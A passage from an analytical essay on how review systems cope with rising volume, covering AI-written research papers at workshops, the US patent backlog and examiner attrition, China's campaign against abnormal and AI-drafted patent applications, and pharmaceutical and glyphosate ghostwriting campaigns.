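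One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalise had not worked, which suited a workshop on negative results and unexpected obstacles. The other two scored too low. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. The trial therefore shows that an AI-written paper could pass review at a fairly undemanding venue when people chose which papers to submit. The models used are now well over a year old.

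The more recent *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used stricter judges. It gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and newer models may do better.

The result is useful for journals because the judges were the original authors, who had studied the same questions and so were unusually well placed to notice a weak experiment or an unsupported conclusion. A journal can rarely find a referee who has already done the work in the manuscript, and would struggle to find one for each of several hundred manuscripts.

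## The United States patent backlog

The US Patent and Trademark Office cannot turn away a complete, paid-for application, so its queue grows whenever applications arrive faster than examiners can process them. The office publishes the queue's length, so one can calculate how much extra volume it could absorb.

### How the queue grew

The number of applications waiting for a first decision rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025. Over the same period, first action pendency, the average wait for that decision, rose from 14.8 to 20.5 months, according to the USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*.

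The backlog grew without a flood of new applications. Between 2021 and 2024, filings for utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how something works, rose only about 3.7%, while the queue of unexamined utility applications grew 21.7%, according to USPTO's *Improving patent inventory and pendency* (2025). On average, the total queue lengthened by more than 60,000 applications a year, or about 13% of the number the office now receives annually. This was partly because the office had lowered its recruitment targets, expecting filings to slow in 2020 and 2021. The slowdown was smaller and shorter than it predicted, according to IPWatchdog's *Vidal Addresses USPTO’s ‘Inherited Backlog’* (2024).

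The queue has since shrunk:

| Date | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| September 2025 | 788,229 |
| April 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |

The April figure comes from USPTO (2026), which announced that first office actions had outnumbered new applications within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade. (US fiscal years end on 30 September.) The August figure comes from *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

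In March 2026, John Squires, the patent office's director, told a House subcommittee that the office aimed to reduce the backlog to about 688,000 applications by the end of September (Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). In August the backlog was still 68,000 above that target, having fallen by only about 32,000 since the previous September, so the office almost certainly missed it. Even so, the backlog is smaller than the office expected two years earlier, when it forecast 820,200 applications for fiscal 2026, as IPWatchdog reported.

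### Why the wait lengthened as the queue shrank

First action pendency rose to 22.2 months in February 2026, although the queue was shorter than a year before. Squires attributes the rise to a decision to work on the oldest applications first. Examiners had dealt with about 70% of the 80,000 oldest cases.

Pendency is the average time applications had waited when an examiner reached them, so it leaves out those still waiting. Suppose examiners reach 100 applications in a week. If all of them are 20 months old, pendency is 20 months. If ten of them are 40 months old instead, pendency is 22 months, even though the office has done the same amount of work and cleared its oldest applications. The explanation is therefore plausible, and pendency should fall once the old applications are gone.

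The wait for a final decision also grew 11% between January 2025 and August 2026, according to GAO. Squires gave the January 2025 average as 26.2 months. If GAO used the same measure, the average is now about 29 months, above the 28.1-month ceiling Squires set for the year.

Delay also affects competitors, because American law extends a patent's life to make up for time the office lost. In fiscal 2025, 74% of the office's actions met the deadlines for avoiding such extensions, short of its 80% target.

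### What a surge would do

The queue at the end of a year equals the queue at the start, plus new applications, minus first office actions. The office received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2%. With that many filings, examiners would have had to issue about 575,000 first actions to cut the queue from 788,229 to 688,000. The table holds that output fixed and varies the filings. The last row uses the 33% growth that journals on ScholarOne saw in early 2026.

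| Filings compared with fiscal 2025 | New applications | First actions | Change in queue | Queue after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 475,000 | 575,000 | −100,000 | 688,000 |
| Up 2% | 485,000 | 575,000 | −91,000 | 698,000 |
| Up 21% | 575,000 | 575,000 | 0 | 788,000 |
| Up 33% | 632,000 | 575,000 | +57,000 | 845,000 |

One year of journal-style growth would more than undo everything the office has achieved since January 2025, even if its examiners hit their target.

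They have not been hitting it. If filings grew 2% again in fiscal 2026, the backlog's fall of 32,000 in eleven months implies about 520,000 first actions a year. At that rate, a 33% rise in filings over fiscal 2025 would add about 112,000 applications to the backlog in a year, and a 9% rise would stop it shrinking.

The calculation assumes that nobody withdraws an application before an examiner reaches it. Some applicants do, which shortens the queue without any examiner work, so examiners' actual output is probably a little lower than 520,000.

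It also assumes that the filings and the queue cover the same types of application. The filings figure appears to exclude design patents, which protect a product's appearance. USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) forecasts 494,000 new utility, plant and reissue applications for fiscal 2027, and working back two years at 2% growth gives almost exactly 475,000. The queue figure probably excludes designs too, since the office reports them separately. USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) puts the design queue at 62,166 in May 2026, down from 86,453 in January 2025. If the queue figure did include designs, they would account for about two-fifths of its fall up to spring 2026, and progress on ordinary inventions would look much weaker.

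### Examiners, and how many leave

The USPTO has about 9,500 patent examiners, according to its official biography of Barry J. Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents. New applications average about 50 a year per examiner. At 1,800 working hours a year, an examiner could spend at most 36 hours on each one, including the search, the first decision, the applicant's arguments and any later rounds, and training and leave reduce that. Issuing 575,000 first actions a year would mean about 60 per examiner, with at most 30 hours for each.

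GAO found that attrition among patent examiners rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and it was still 7.6% in the 12 months to August 2026. In a workforce of 9,500, that means about 720 departures a year, up from about 275. The office wants to add 542 examining positions in fiscal 2027, which would require hiring roughly 1,260 people at that attrition rate. In April 2026 it was about halfway to its hiring goal.

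The office's own forecasts show how sensitive the queue is to staffing. USPTO compares first action pendency with and without the extra positions, which would rise from 542 in 2027 to 899 in 2031:

| Fiscal year | With extra positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18.1 months | 18.9 months |
| 2028 | 16.0 months | 18.3 months |
| 2029 | 14.8 months | 19.1 months |
| 2030 | 13.7 months | 20.5 months |
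| 2031 | 12.7 months | 22.4 months |

With about 8% more positions, the forecast wait is 12.7 months instead of 22.4. A small annual shortfall or surplus adds up over five years, as it did between 2020 and 2025. Both forecasts assume that filings keep growing steadily at about 2% a year.

In September 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office announced a goal of cutting unexamined applications to fewer than 599,000 but gave no date. The Government Accountability Office found that the patent office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless attrition falls, even with examiners doing more work.

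Several changes may have pushed people out. A government-wide order in January 2025 required federal employees to return to the office, though union agreements protected most examiners' right to work from home. The patent office ended union representation for patent staff that August and laid off about 1% of its workforce on 30 September, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap*. The last two changes came too late to explain much of the fiscal 2025 figure. Heavier workloads may matter more. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the backlog campaign could keep attrition high. The union has reason to be hostile, but the former officials have no obvious reason to be, and GAO's own projection does not rely on either group's opinion.

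### What reduced the backlog

Most of the improvement seems to have come from getting existing examiners to examine more. The office cut the time they spent on training, temporary assignments and other duties, moved former examiners back from other jobs, and paid bonuses for extra work. By May 2025, 66 former examiners and 24 supervisors had volunteered to return, and a bonus scheme for the most backlogged areas had more than 2,400 volunteers. Those in the scheme had examined over 4,300 applications, only about half a percent of the queue.

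These schemes were too small, at least in their early months, to reverse the backlog's growth. It had gone from growing by about 60,000 applications a year to shrinking by about 35,000. That change takes roughly ten more first actions a year from each of the 9,500 examiners, and cutting other duties across the workforce could plausibly produce that many. But the office can cut those duties only once, and losing some of them will do harm. Examiners who get less training now may work more slowly or make more mistakes later.

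Some of the work has also moved to another queue. Requests for continued examination, which give a rejected applicant another round of review, have risen sharply, partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. The headline backlog figure excludes these requests because it counts only unexamined applications. The forecast for fiscal 2027 includes 494,000 new filings and 136,000 others, most of which are presumably requests for continued examination.

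### The examiners' AI tools

Examiners have had AI search since 2021, when the office released a tool that finds documents similar to a given one. A second tool, Similarity Search, followed in 2022, and the office made AI search mandatory for every application in July 2025. Squires says the tools have brought more foreign documents into the record, which should help examiners catch inventions already described in other languages. The testimony gives no figure for time saved. The queue kept growing for more than two years after Similarity Search appeared, so the tools alone did not stop its growth, although mandatory use may have helped since.

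USPTO plans to go beyond search tools with software that drafts and reviews office actions, summarises applications and checks claims against the rules on what can be patented and how clearly an application must describe it. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an April webinar, describes the deployment of generative AI as deliberate. The stated goal is to "virtually eliminate" the queue. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October that AI agents could shorten the review process to one year, partly because examiners would be able to phone applicants (Graham, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, 2026).

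*AI Use at the USPTO*, a commentary by the patent law firm OBWB, warns that an examiner using SCOUT, one of the office's AI tools, could write a rejection that looks reasonable but misreads the application or the earlier technology. The applicant would then have to argue back, and the examiner would have to go through another round, which could offset the time saved by faster drafting.

In October 2025 the office also began a pilot that used an AI search to find up to ten earlier documents that might defeat each application, and sent the list to the applicant before examination. An applicant who sees such a document can narrow the claims or abandon the application before an examiner has spent any time on it. The office will need to evaluate the pilot well to know whether it saved time. In 2025 GAO found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 earlier pilots to decide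 whether to expand them.

The European Patent Office, which receives about 200,000 applications a year, already sends applicants a search report and a preliminary opinion before they decide whether to pay for full examination. It also charges renewal fees on pending applications from the third year after filing, which gives applicants a reason to drop inventions they no longer care about. The United States charges no renewal fees on pending applications.

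### Has quality suffered?

In fiscal 2025, the patent office's own reviewers found that examiners had correctly applied the rules on whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented in 97.9% of cases, on novelty in 96.2%, on obviousness in 94.6% and on the description in 94.8%. All four rates beat the office's targets, and in April 2026 the office said it was still exceeding them.

Taken separately, the four rates overstate patent quality, because a patent is sound only if it meets every requirement. GAO's 2025 report found that between 92% and 98% of patents met each requirement, but only 84% met all four. If errors under the four requirements were unrelated, multiplying the fiscal 2025 rates would also give about 84%, so roughly one decision in six would contain at least one error.

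GAO also questioned the reviews that supervisors use to judge examiners, which probably overstate how well examiners follow the rules. It found that an examiner could pass even if every piece of work the supervisor checked contained an error. The office changed its appraisals in 2021 to put more weight on quality, but it never checked whether this improved patents. A push for more output puts particular strain on this system, because examiners have exact targets for the number of applications they must finish, while the check on their mistakes is weak.

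### AI-drafted applications

Chatbots have not yet caused a surge in American patent filings like the one in journal submissions. Filings rose 2% in fiscal 2025, and the patent office expects the same growth in 2027.

That total does not show how many of the applications a language model drafted. An attorney who drafts in two days instead of two weeks may file the same number of applications and charge less, or take on more clients who would have filed anyway. OBWB thinks that applications drafted mainly by AI, full of buzzwords but short on substance, are unlikely to get past examiners. That may be right, but examiners still have to spend time rejecting them.

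In US patent law, inventorship depends on who made the invention, regardless of who wrote the application. American courts have held that only a human can be an inventor, and the patent office revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. According to Squires, the same legal standard applies whether or not the inventor used AI. That standard is conception, which means a person had a definite and complete idea of the working invention in mind. Under the guidance, AI is a tool like laboratory equipment.

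If an engineer asks a chatbot for a way to lock a folding bicycle's hinge and files the resulting design unchanged, it is doubtful whether the engineer conceived anything. An engineer who worked out the latch and used the chatbot to calculate its dimensions is the inventor. The examiner will usually treat the two applications alike, because the office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. Inventorship is likely to come up only if the patent ends up in court, where a rival can demand the engineer's records. The court may also disagree with the office, because, as IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) points out, examination guidance binds examiners but not judges.

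Similarly, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its factual statements have support. Relying on a chatbot's word is not a reasonable inquiry. Inventors and their attorneys also owe the office a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose anything they know that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent. A court that finds they deliberately hid something important can refuse to enforce the whole patent.

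Neither rule requires detecting AI text, because the signer is responsible for every sentence, regardless of who or what wrote it. This is an advantage over the conference policies on AI text. But the duty of candour covers only what people know, and applicants have no duty to search for earlier inventions. Someone who files 500 machine-drafted applications without looking for earlier work has nothing to disclose and leaves the searching to examiners.

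### What fees and publication hold back

Submitting a manuscript is usually free, but filing 1,000 US patent applications costs a small business about $730,000 in basic, search and examination fees, and a large company about $2 million, before attorneys' fees. A small business also pays $80 for each claim beyond 20 and $240 for each independent claim beyond three, so using a chatbot to add 200 claims would raise its fees.

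These fees deter people who expect little from a patent, but they do not cover what the patent side of the office spends, which was $3.8 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $8,000 for each new application. Issue and renewal fees make up the difference. A large company pays $1,290 when its patent issues and then $14,470 in three renewal fees if it keeps the patent for its full life. Renewal fees brought in about $2.06 billion in fiscal 2025, or 46% of all the office collected for patents and trademarks.

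The system therefore depends on a reasonable share of applications becoming patents worth renewing. A 33% rise in filings would be about 157,000 extra applications. These would bring in about $314 million upfront if they all came from large companies, or about $115 million if they all came from small businesses. Examining them would cost about $630 million, even at half the $8,000 average per application. Applications that examiners reject would never bring in the renewal fees to close that gap.

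The office could not raise its fees quickly, either, because changing them takes about two years, according to former director Kappos (2026) in *Renewal of USPTO Fee Setting Authority*. Its power to set fees was also due to expire on 15 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. At a hearing that month, some lawmakers suggested attaching conditions to that power because they disliked the office's recent policies, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*. The office expects to start fiscal 2027 with a patent reserve of about $1.3 billion, enough for nearly four months of spending. Kappos recalls that, without a reserve, the office froze hiring when fees fell after 2009. By May 2010, it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine.

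Publication also discourages companies with valuable manufacturing secrets from filing. The office normally publishes even applications that it later rejects, so a company can reveal its secret to rivals without getting a patent, and the published text counts as prior art against its own later applications. Publication doesn't deter people who have no secret to lose, such as those who file mainly to collect a subsidy, as many applicants in China have done, or to create prior art that blocks others' patents.

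Squires told Congress that some people submit large numbers of applications without paying the fees or intending to pursue a patent, and that processing them wastes significant resources. Other filers falsely claim the fee discounts meant for small businesses and individuals. In 2025 the office set up a fraud unit that checks those claims, collects the missing fees and can impose penalties.

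## China's campaign against abnormal patent applications

China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), flagged almost a million applications as abnormal in 2022, according to *China Updates Regulations Against Applying for Abnormal Patent Applications* (2023), a post on American patent attorney Aaron Wininger's blog, China IP Law Update. That is about twice as many applications as the American patent office now receives in a year. CNIPA calls an application abnormal when it believes the applicant acted in bad faith, for example by copying an earlier invention or making up test results. Nearly all of the 2022 applications arrived before ChatGPT's release. People filed them because a Chinese patent could be valuable even if nobody made the product.

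### Why a useless patent was worth having

Local governments paid people to file patent applications and paid again when CNIPA granted a patent. When the payments exceeded the fees, an applicant could profit from an invention that did not work. Patents also helped companies qualify as high-tech enterprises, which pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of the usual 25%. Officials counted patents when awarding research projects and professional titles and when assessing universities.

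The head of an agency that lost its licence told China Intellectual Property News, a newspaper that CNIPA oversees, that companies mostly wanted patents to obtain official qualifications. Individuals paid to be named as inventors, usually to get a professional title or a promotion (吴, 2026, *重拳出击！坚决斩断专利造假黑灰产业链*). Paper mills sell places on author lists to people with much the same need.

The utility model, a short-term patent on a product's shape or structure, was the easiest kind to get. CNIPA traditionally granted these patents after checking the paperwork, without examining whether the design was new or inventive.

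CNIPA has had rules against abnormal patent applications since 2007, when it issued *关于规范专利申请行为的若干规定*. Under these rules, it could refuse fee discounts, but it could only recommend that local governments withhold or reclaim the subsidies they paid for such applications. In 2017 it ordered intellectual property offices at every level to withhold the subsidies.

Ending the subsidies has taken years. In January 2026, CNIPA's deputy director, Rui Wenbiao, said that work to remove all local payments for patent filings and grants was still under way, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Rui also said that nine government departments had told officials not to use patent counts as the main criterion for promotions, project funding or company certification.

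The government still sets a patent target, but since 2021 it has counted only "high-value" invention patents. These reached 16 per 10,000 people in 2025. The government wants at least 22 within five years, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at improving innovation* (2026). In a country of 1.4 billion people, that means about 840,000 more patents, so local officials still have a patent count to raise.

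### What makes an application abnormal

The current definition comes from CNIPA's *规范申请专利行为的规定* (2023), in force since 20 January 2024. It lists seven kinds of conduct and adds a catch-all for other bad-faith filing. The examples on the right are invented.

| Conduct | Example |
|---|---|
| Several applications with the same content, or simple recombinations of features | Thirty bicycle hinges that differ only in their screws |
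| Made-up inventions, data or effects, or copied and patched-together earlier work | A hinge with strength tests that nobody ran |
| Content that a computer mostly generated at random | Software that shuffles latch shapes |
| Inventions that defy technical sense, make a product worse or pile up needless parts | A hinge with six locks that all do the same job |
| Several applications with no real research behind them and no reasonable explanation | A company without a workshop that files for hinges, rice cookers and drug coatings |
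| Linked applications deliberately scattered across names, dates or places | Nine companies that file for one person |
| Improper transfers, or false changes of inventor | A sale of places on the inventor list |

Under its 2021 *关于规范申请专利行为的办法*, CNIPA could flag any invention clearly beyond the applicant's actual ability and resources, which could catch a lone inventor with one good idea. Since 2024 it has used a narrower test of whether someone who filed several applications did any real research, and it accepts a reasonable explanation as a defence.

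The provisions most relevant to AI are older than chatbots. CNIPA's *关于规范专利申请行为的若干规定（2017）* (2017) expanded the list of abnormal applications to include those with obviously made-up experimental data and those for designs whose shapes, patterns or colours a computer had generated at random.

On 31 March 2026 CNIPA applied the same principle to AI agents such as OpenClaw, saying that applicants who use them to make up inventions or patch content together are filing in bad faith. Applicants who do this in quantity face warnings and fines, and patent agents who help them can lose their licences, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Warns Against Using AI Agents Including OpenClaw in Drafting Patent Application*. CNIPA did not ban AI drafting outright, but it warned people with genuine inventions that an AI agent could describe features incorrectly or leak the invention before filing, which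 can destroy its novelty. The patent attorneys' association had gone further in September 2025 and barred its members from generating application documents directly with AI, according to IIPLA's *China’s ACPAA Prohibits AI-Generated Patent Documents and Price Undercutting Among Members*.

CNIPA's *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025) has required applicants since January 2026 to give true identity details for every inventor, and they still may not name an AI system as one. As in the United States, examiners do not normally check whether the named people made the invention unless they have evidence that they did not.

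### From flag to penalty

CNIPA can question an application at any stage from filing to appeal, on its own initiative or after a tip-off. If it suspects the thirty hinge applications, a special team or an authorised examiner sends the applicant a notice with a deadline. The applicant can withdraw the applications or defend them with an explanation and evidence. If the applicant fails to answer without good reason, CNIPA treats the applications as withdrawn. If the answer is unconvincing, CNIPA refuses them, and the applicant can appeal through the ordinary re-examination procedure.

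This spares examiners thirty separate obviousness rejections, because the applicant has to produce evidence of research, which is hard if none took place.

CNIPA can also penalize applicants by refusing fee discounts and demanding repayment of earlier ones. Someone who repeatedly files abnormal applications within five years can lose the discount on everything filed in that period. CNIPA can publish the case, enter it in a national credit database and remove the applications from its statistics, which keeps local governments from claiming credit for them. Recipients must return all or part of any subsidies and awards. Applicants with many abnormal filings lose eligibility for the national patent award, according to a notice on the website of the Xuchang Administration for Market Regulation. CNIPA refers suspected crimes to the police or prosecutors.

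### Filings and grants since the crackdown

By December 2021, CNIPA had flagged about 815,000 applications as abnormal that year. It flagged 597,000 in 2024, about 10% of the year's filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The decline since 2022 could mean that applicants filed fewer bad applications, that CNIPA searched less, or that applicants disguised bad applications better. The totals also do not show how many applicants withdrew their applications or successfully defended them.

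Filings and grants changed sharply in 2025. The filing figures below come mainly from China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*, and the grant figures from Schwegman, Wininger's law firm.

| Type | Filed 2024 | Filed 2025 | Change | Granted 2024 | Granted 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 1,828,054 | 1,927,500 | +5.4% | 1,044,777 | 971,930 | −7.0% |
| Utility models | 3,184,652 | 2,649,201 | −16.8% | 2,009,657 | 1,461,369 | −27.3% |
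| Designs | 819,213 | 750,863 | −8.3% | 643,318 | 666,245 | +3.6% |

Utility models account for most of the decline. Grants peaked at 3,119,990 in 2021, according to National Law Review, and have since fallen by more than half. Filings kept rising until 2024, so for about three years CNIPA rejected more utility models without reducing the number filed.

The effect of losing subsidies on the 2025 drop in filings is hard to separate from that of CNIPA's other measures. In the same years, CNIPA was flagging applications and closing agencies, and it had begun to refuse utility models that obviously lacked inventiveness. Filings abroad are a better test of the subsidies' effect because CNIPA does not examine them. According to Managing IP's *Data*, Chinese companies' filings at major patent offices fell after the government cancelled subsidies, and local lawyers expected the decline to continue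 for years. This suggests that the loss of subsidies reduced filings, although tighter company budgets would have the same effect.

Chinese applicants filed 32% more invention applications in 2025 than in 2020. Some of them may have switched from utility models, since only invention patents count towards the national target. The filing and grant figures cannot show whether the inventions improved. CNIPA still cut the average examination time for inventions from 20 months to 15 over those five years, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Work Report of the 2026 Directors’ Conference* (2026).

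### Five thousand borrowed companies

In 2025 CNIPA penalised 256 agencies and practitioners for serious violations, revoked 180 agency licences and cancelled the practice registrations of 8,755 patent agents, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Progress of Building a Rule-of-Law Government* (2026). The last figure may include people who had stopped practising. One target was "certificate lending", in which a firm lists a qualified agent who does not work there. In November 2025 CNIPA began a joint campaign with the police and the market regulator, and the three authorities extended it through 2026, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Announces 2026 to be Year of Rectification* (2026).

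Many of the heaviest penalties trace back to one dealer, whom 吴 identifies only as Xu. From November 2023, Xu bought company and personal data online, used it to register more than 5,000 company accounts in CNIPA's filing system, and sold the accounts in packages. Within about a year, companies linked to some of these accounts had filed 14,000 applications through more than 200 agencies. A court sentenced Xu to three and a half years in prison for violating citizens' personal information.

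The packages let agencies get around a rule against applying for patents themselves. The head of one agency in Hefei bought nine packages at 320 yuan each and used them to file 57 invented applications. The false identities cost about 50 yuan (roughly $7) per application, and each company had about six applications, too few to stand out. At a second Hefei agency, investigators found 43 forged electronic company seals. At a third agency, in Changsha, two partners were lending out their certificates, and 19 franchised branches rented the agency's licence to file 451 of the applications.

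CNIPA learned of the network from police in Shanxi province, who had been investigating stolen personal data. CNIPA's new identity rules may not stop similar networks. Agencies must now verify applicants' identities, according to Kilpatrick's *China’s Revised Patent Guidelines & Drafting Strategy* (2025), but Xu's packages included identity cards, business licences, a letter of authorisation and a photograph of the company's legal representative holding the letter. An agency that checked only documents would have accepted them. Some of the buyers were agencies, so the rule relies on checks by firms that CNIPA suspects.

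### Honest applicants

Documented cases of wrongly flagged applicants are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because there is no ruling when an honest applicant gives up. If 2% of the 597,000 flags in 2024 were wrong, they affected about 12,000 genuine applications.

Some of the signals CNIPA has used could easily flag honest applicants. In a January 2022 notice, it treated patents that lapse within a year of grant as irregular, according to National Law Review. Someone who files only for a subsidy has no reason to pay to keep the patent, but a small inventor who has run out of money may also let one lapse. Under the same notice, CNIPA drew up a list of applicants with proven research ability and screened their filings less. That protects established companies and universities from being wrongly flagged, but not newcomers.

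The burden of proof also differs before and after grant. An applicant who receives an abnormal-filing notice must supply evidence or lose the application. After grant, anyone who uses CNIPA's good-faith requirement to attack the patent must supply the evidence, according to National Law Review. CNIPA has ruled that this requirement concerns the applicant's conduct and is separate from technical faults such as a lack of inventiveness.

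### What journals could copy

CNIPA can act on identity, filing history and money because it receives every Chinese application, licenses the agents and controls fee discounts. A journal cannot fine authors, shut down a broker or change a hospital's promotion rules. It can compare its submissions with those of other publishers only through schemes such as the STM Integrity Hub. Governments could do more by telling hospitals and universities not to judge people mainly by the number of papers they publish, as the nine Chinese departments did for patents.

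Journals could more easily copy the notice procedure. An editor who receives a suspicious batch of manuscripts could ask for the original images or instrument files and treat the manuscripts as withdrawn if no one replies. This would take little reviewer time, but authors with genuine data would need enough time to reply and a way to appeal.

CNIPA's tests of content are less promising because they work best on crude fakes. A language model can write a coherent application for a plausible hinge, with consistent but invented test results, and then another on a different subject that shares no wording with the first. Neither would look copied, random or absurd, and an examiner could not tell from the text that the tests never happened. Asking whether the applicant did any research might catch the fraud, but it might also catch someone who used AI to design forty working hinges without a workshop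 and whose patents might be sound.

So far, poor quality has limited the profits. One agent told 吴 that half a year of making up inventions had produced more than 80 applications but no patents, and had not covered the cost of the stolen identities. With better drafting, a few of those applications might have succeeded, and selling the patents might have made the business profitable.

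## Coordinated campaigns to steer a field

Coordinated agenda-setting means planning many submissions together to try to change what a field treats as important or settled. A company that sells a drug or a weedkiller might do this to influence what doctors and regulators read. People who buy papers from a mill, by contrast, want a publication and rarely care what it says.

The papers in such a campaign can use real data and carry the names of real experts. Suppose a company commissions twenty accurate reviews of its drug's benefits and none of its side effects. A referee who sees only one of the reviews may find nothing false, but a doctor who searches for the drug will get too favorable an impression of it.

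### Drug-company ghostwriting

The best-documented campaign promoted hormone therapy for menopause. The American drug company Wyeth sold Premarin, an estrogen pill, and Prempro, which combines estrogen with a second hormone. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used about 1,500 court documents to reconstruct how Wyeth got favourable articles into print. Fugh-Berman had seen the documents as a paid expert witness in the litigation but was not paid for the article.

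Wyeth hired DesignWrite, a medical writing company, which reported producing more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters on the Premarin products between 1997 and 2003. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the ghostwriting involved 18 medical journals. DesignWrite wrote the first draft of an article and revised it to suit Wyeth. The academic who would sign the article received it only after Wyeth had approved it, and the academic's comments went into a third draft. DesignWrite then helped submit the paper. It charged $20,000 per review article, later $25,000, and Wyeth assigned it 20 review articles in 1997. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing.

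The topics of the ghostwritten articles followed the marketing. In 1998 a randomised trial found that hormone therapy did not prevent further heart trouble in women who already had heart disease, but the articles kept defending its benefits for the heart. In 2002 a much larger trial in healthy women found no protection against heart disease and a higher risk of breast cancer and stroke. The planned messages then shifted to skin, sexual health and quality of life. A slideshow titled "Setting the Scientific Agenda" advised the publications team to find gaps in the data and fill them with review papers.

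Many of the sentences were defensible when they appeared. A 1998 review said that the evidence did not definitively link hormone therapy to breast cancer, and observational studies suggested that the therapy protected the heart. But Fugh-Berman says that many other articles disputed the link with breast cancer or falsely implied that cancers in women on the therapy were less aggressive. In 2003 a DesignWrite employee relayed the marketing team's wish to keep data on metabolic effects out of a drug's main paper, because including them would make the paper useless for promotion.

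Peer review did not stop the articles. DesignWrite's staff answered the referees, sometimes scolding them for criticising a marketing message. Some academics resisted, including one who found many factual errors in a draft and refused to sign until the company had made numerous changes.

Wyeth also paid $413,141 for an expert meeting on breast health, the resulting journal supplement and the supplement's accreditation as medical training. The journal sent the supplement to 128,000 physicians, so Wyeth paid about $3 per physician. One of the journal's two reviewers later signed a ghostwritten article for Wyeth.

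More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims against Wyeth over breast cancer, and one of their lawyers came across the documents. *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* asked the court to unseal them. According to the journal's editorial *Ghostwriting* (2009), a judge agreed on 24 July 2009, and the documents became public a week later, 12 years after DesignWrite's first plan for Premarin. The editors wanted journals to retract every article with proven ghostwriting and to ban authors who had concealed it. Fugh-Berman thinks the articles almost certainly contributed to the therapy's widespread use, but the documents cannot show how many prescriptions the articles produced.

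Lawsuits also revealed how Merck produced papers on Vioxx, a painkiller that the company withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Court documents, mostly from 1996 to 2004, show that Merck's staff or hired writers prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics as authors. Researchers who compared the documents with the published articles reported in 2008 that 22 of 24 clinical trial papers disclosed Merck's funding. Only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or payments to the author.

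Review articles suit this kind of campaign because they need no new data and readers rely on the author's judgement of which studies matter. Fugh-Berman notes that court records and press investigations have documented ghostwriting for several other drugs, including the antidepressants Paxil and Zoloft.

### The glyphosate review

A campaign may not need dozens of papers. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup, the glyphosate weedkiller developed by Monsanto, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit brought the company's internal emails to light. In one, an employee suggested keeping costs down on a new paper by having Monsanto write it while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

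The review kept its standing for another eight years. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025), by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, who studies scientific discourse, reports that the review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate. Agencies including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited it without a caveat after 2017. When some Wikipedia editors tried to note its origins, more senior editors removed the notes and kept the review as a source, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

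Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the article in July 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, investigated within a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November. Van den Berg said nobody had complained directly before, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The main reason given was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without credit. Van den Berg also criticised the authors for basing their conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. The notice took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

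Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgements had thanked the company's scientists. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), 66 signatories call the retraction censorship and demand its reversal. They argue that the missing studies belonged to competitors, that the review disclosed this, and that regulators who later saw all the data reached similar conclusions. They also note that the European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its assessment.

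These arguments are reasons not to treat the retraction as evidence that glyphosate is dangerous. They do less to defend the paper, because its readers thought three outside experts had weighed the evidence. Some of the support is also less independent than it looks. The signatories cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who is one of them. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the review's publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating it and a 2013 paper over similar claims. Both appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose current editor-in-chief is also a signatory.

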